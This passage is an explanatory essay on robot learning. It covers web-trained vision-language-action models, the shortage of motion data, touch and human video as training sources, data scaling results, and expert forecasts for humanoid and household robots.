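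The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert objected in 2023 that a robot can learn what to do from the web, but not how to move. Edward Johns of Imperial College holds much the same view. For example, a robot can learn from a web page that a jar opens anticlockwise, but not how hard to grip the lid.

RT-2 bears them out almost exactly, since its web training improved the choice of object and target but added no motions. Vanhoucke doesn't really dispute this. By March 2024 he was calling an understanding of physical interaction the missing ingredient. The disagreement is over how much it matters that a model chooses what the robot should do.

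This objection is much more damaging for a robot hand than for a car. Vanhoucke calls driving the simplest robotics problem in one respect, because the car has to decide only two numbers, how much to steer and how much to accelerate or brake. Most other robots have to decide many more. Most of the difficulty on the road is working out what other people are about to do and what an odd scene means, so a model that contributes only the "what" can still help a great deal.

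Later VLAs handle objects more skillfully than RT-2. The Cognitive Revolution lists robots using food tongs, closing ziplock bags and folding origami among the Gemini Robotics demonstrations. These show that a VLA can learn delicate movements, which RT-2 left in doubt, but not that the movements came from the web, since the model also had to learn to control a robot. The gap between "what" and "how" remains a research problem. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, a paper from September 2026, tries to help VLAs handle new combinations of things they know by correcting where they act without disturbing how they move.

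The best evidence against Lambert and Johns comes from GPT-6 Astra, which is not a VLA. In the 2026 Stanford tests, it folded a towel and wiped a mark off a table with no robot training. RT-2 had done poorly at similar jobs. Lambert and Johns's objection is therefore too strong as a general rule. A capable model can work out some movements itself when it has time to place the gripper, look and adjust. But this method suits only slow work, and on the familiar tasks in Anthropic's kitchen tests, MolmoAct, which had learned its movements from robot data, still did best on its own.

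## Whether more data will give robots general skills

Vanhoucke thinks robotics has far too few recordings like those MolmoAct learned from. According to TubeGraph's summary of the Redpoint interview, he said in February 2025 that models trained on the web already supplied much of the visual knowledge and common sense a robot needs, and that the bottleneck was now getting large amounts of good data about motion.

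A simulator can produce such data cheaply. Vanhoucke values simulation for teaching robots to walk and navigate, but he thinks it has worked less well for manipulation because of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a robot applies behaviour learned in simulation to the real world. Engineers struggle to tune the simulated physics and to produce enough different kinds of contact. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) explains that contact is hard to simulate because materials bend slightly and friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

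Vanhoucke favours collecting data on real robots. A person can guide the robot's arm by hand, move a second arm that the robot copies, or control the robot remotely (teleoperation). Teleoperation recordings fit the robot closely because the robot itself made the movements. But the RAI Institute notes that operators find it hard to work with human speed and dexterity, often because they can't feel the forces involved. Vanhoucke also hopes that robots will eventually learn by watching videos of people.

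He left two large questions open. One is whether motion generalises as perception does. A vision model that has seen many cups will recognise a new one, but a robot that can open jars may have learned nothing about wringing out a cloth. The other is whether robots follow scaling laws like those researchers have found for language models, whose performance improves predictably with size, data or computing power.

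### One model for many robots

Some companies build the most capable humanoid they can and plan to develop its intelligence afterwards. Others develop a general model first and expect to move it from one machine to another. Vanhoucke thought the second approach had made faster progress, citing RT-X, a pair of models trained on data from many kinds of robot.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. The combined dataset holds more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and covers 527 skills, most of them forms of picking up and placing objects. Vanhoucke, Goldberg, Levine and Johns are all co-authors.

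The researchers did little to standardize the data across robots. They chose one camera view from each collection and described every movement with seven numbers, much as RT-2 does. They did not align the coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could move two robots in different ways. They then trained the RT-1 and RT-2 designs on data from nine robot arms.

Levine described the test in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026). The team sent the trained model to a few of the contributing laboratories, which compared it with their own systems on their own tasks, such as routing cables or putting objects in drawers. Its success rate was on average 50% higher than theirs, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 60%.

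The result is impressive because each laboratory had spent a long time tuning its own system. But the pooled data may not fully explain the result, since those systems could also differ from RT-X in design. Most of the recordings show picking and placing, so the test is better evidence of transfer between robots than of transfer between skills.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

To quantify the shortage, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Text alone gives a similar figure. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each equivalent to three quarters of a word, someone reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 89,000 years to read them all.

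The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of robot experience, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At a rate of one year of robot experience per calendar year, matching the language data would take 100,000 years.

The collection rate is the weakest assumption, because companies can buy more robots. Recording continuously, 10,000 robots would gather 100,000 robot-years of data in ten years, or in thirty years at eight hours a day. Datasets have already grown quickly. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the company Generalist AI reported in 2025 that it had trained on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years. A dataset of that size cuts the shortfall from a factor of 100,000 to about 3,200. Levine thinks real-world data is "not actually that costly" by industrial standards, and compares the work to building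 a house or a bridge.

The calculation for 10,000 robots leaves out the people needed to operate them, the time lost to repairs, and the variety of the data. If all 10,000 robots fold the same towel, most of the recordings are worthless. Ambi had already collected 22 years of robot data from sorting more than 100 million packages, but nobody would expect that data to teach a robot to cook.

The comparison with language is also questionable. Nobody has shown that an hour of movement is equivalent to an hour of reading, and robot models now start with knowledge from the web, so they may need less movement data. The 100,000-year figure measures how much smaller robot datasets are than language datasets, not how much data a general-purpose robot needs.

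Goldberg proposes making robots useful first, with conventional engineering. Engineers can divide a job into parts, use geometry and physics where these are reliable, and add learning where they are not. The robots then make money while producing data, which improves them and prepares them for related jobs. Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them, and Waymo's cars learned to merge on highways. Goldberg accepts that systems learned entirely from data will eventually win, but doubts that investors will wait. He made the same case in a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

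Waymo's separate safety check fits this approach, but Vanhoucke has more faith in starting with a general model, while Goldberg would start with a particular job. Levine cautions that some repetitive jobs teach a model little after the first few hours. He says the best for training are those a robot can do fairly well but still gets wrong in new ways.

### What touch adds, and what substitutes lose

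More recordings won't help if they leave out information the robot needs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies are making this mistake by training humanoids on videos of people's hands, which don't record touch. He considers teleoperation only slightly better, because the operator gets little or no sense of touch.

Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language after engineers had put the data into a form that preserved what people need. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods from telephone networks, whose engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener must hear. There is no similar history for touch, and nobody has a good way to record it, store it or play it back to someone else.

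Vanhoucke illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The experiment shows how much a person who learned with touch depends on it. A machine that learned without touch might find another method, and the woman did eventually light the match. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that sceptics once said a machine could not master language from text alone. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. He also said he objected to training on ordinary video alone, not to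 other kinds of sensor.

Brooks cited fifteen challenges for humanoids, proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, as a sign of how far robots had to go. Levine says that by December 2025 his company, Physical Intelligence, could do almost all of them, including washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. It used its existing model and a little extra data for each task. This is good evidence that those tasks need less than Brooks implied, but because each one took extra data, it doesn't answer his other complaint, that a robot's skill at one task rarely extends to the next.

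Levine also has doubts about training robots on video and simulation. According to readers of his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that a more capable model is better at telling a substitute from the real thing, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over, and that engineers weaken the model if they hide the difference. One reader called this a tautology, since the best practice for a task is obviously the task itself, and said the useful question was how much real practice a robot needs. Levine replied that quite a few readers had found the article either obviously right or obviously wrong, in about equal numbers.

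He still sees a use for substitutes. A pilot can learn from a crude flight simulator, he told Automated, because the pilot already knows how the real world works. He thinks robots should likewise learn from large amounts of real data first, with video and simulation added later. Vanhoucke's position is similar, though he puts more hope in video. Brooks agrees with both men that robots lack the right data, but he thinks the missing data for dexterity would come from a sense that almost nobody is recording.

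### What happened as datasets grew

The answer to Vanhoucke's second question is a qualified yes. Nobody had established comprehensive scaling laws for robots when *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* appeared in 2024, but researchers have since measured robots trained on far more data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks rose steadily as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with a similar trend on each of three kinds of robot.

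*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) covers a wider range and tests robots on unfamiliar tasks without further training. These are the results for one of its two robots:

| Hours of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

The curve has not begun to level off, but a hundred times more data still left the robot failing more than half the time. The researchers did not hold computing power constant, so data may not explain the whole gain. Between the last two rows, failures fell from 72.7% to 55.9% while the data grew sixfold. If failures kept falling at that rate, a 90% success rate would require about 125,000 times more data, or 430,000 years of it. An extrapolation from two points is very crude, and better methods or a little practice on each task would greatly reduce the data needed. Still, it suggests Goldberg is right to doubt that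 collecting data will be enough on its own.

The same experiment offers some evidence on whether motion generalises. The second robot had less than two hours of its own recordings for six groups of skills. In five of the six, the model trained on 300 hours never succeeded, while the one trained on 30,000 hours sometimes did. The larger model flipped objects successfully 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of that robot's own data. But the larger pool may have contained plenty of flipping by other robots, so this too is stronger evidence of transfer between robots than between motions.

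Precision makes the data problem much worse. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks. The failure rate fell as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data cut failures by the same proportion. The amount of data N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = a + b / (P − c),

where P is the error the task allows and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. As P approaches c, the amount of data needed shoots up. Suppose c is 1 millimetre and that tightening the allowed error from 5 millimetres to 3 takes ten times more data. Tightening it from 3 millimetres to 2 then takes a hundred times more again.

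Many scaling studies measure loss, the error in a model's predictions on recordings it has not seen, because that is cheaper than running a robot. The survey *Physical AI* concludes that researchers have not yet established a dependable link between loss and success on a real robot. *UniWAM* (2026) found that the two improved together, but only within a single family of models. The survey also mentions a result from Generalist AI: models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve. This may be a problem for robots that must react quickly, because larger models take longer to run.

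According to Vanderbilt University (2026), Matthew Johnson-Roberson, a dean there, thinks robotics lacks a simple learning objective like the one that let language models grow so quickly, and he considers this a more basic problem than a lack of data. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) do have a simple objective, which is to predict the recorded movement, but a robot can closely match that movement and still drop the glass it is holding.

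### Learning from videos of people

Vanhoucke's hope for video has partly come true. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch, Levine and colleagues recorded people wearing head and wrist cameras while they did several household jobs, collecting three to five hours of video per job. Software tracked their hand positions, and the researchers trained a VLA on these movements together with robot data.

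| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, and the others measure how many objects or eggs the robot handled correctly. The homes were new to the robot, but people had recorded the videos in them. Without videos from the test homes, a model trained on data from many homes succeeded less than a third of the time.

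The study supports Levine's view on the order of training. Human video did not help when the model had little or no robot training, but it clearly helped once the model had learned from many scenes and tasks. The video was then nearly as useful as new data from the robot itself on two of three tasks, but the robot data was much better for table clearing.

It is also consistent with Brooks's objection. The researchers could not easily tell from video how far a hand had closed around an object, so the model learned to use its gripper from robot data alone. The videos were also purpose-made. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but doubts anyone will soon be able to extract precise finger movements from it.

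More human video seems to help with dexterity. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and found that each doubling of the data reduced the loss by almost the same amount, while performance on real robots improved. The paper reports no diminishing returns in this sense, but each further reduction requires twice as many additional hours as the one before. In *UniWAM*, human video began to help only when the training data reached about 1,000 hours.

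Nvidia trained *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoids, on a mixture of real robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. The model beat strong competing models on simulated tests and carried out two-handed tasks on a real humanoid. These results fit Levine's approach of using substitutes alongside real data, but because the model was trained on the whole mixture, they don't show how much the synthetic data contributed.

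### Workplaces before homes

Vanhoucke considers humanoid robots both overhyped and underhyped. Investors have put a lot of money into them without any guarantee of success, and funding could disappear if those investors lose patience. But he also thinks wider progress in robotics depends on humanoids succeeding, which makes them more important than many people realise.

Brooks is more pessimistic. He thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, and he advises people to stay three metres from any full-size robot that walks. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and can do far more damage when it falls.

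Vanhoucke expects general-purpose household robots to take much longer than workplace robots, because a robot in a home must be extremely safe and must not break things. He expects mobile robots to arrive sooner in warehouses, factories, offices, hospitals and local delivery, where businesses can manage the cost of damage more easily.

Levine is more optimistic about homes. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household. By May 2026 he saw a different bottleneck from Vanhoucke's. He said basic motor skills had improved so much that judgement over a long task was becoming the harder problem. One of his company's robots washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. The company's early deployments are in workplaces, as Vanhoucke would expect. One robot makes coffee in the company's office,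 and another has folded boxes at a chocolate factory across the street.
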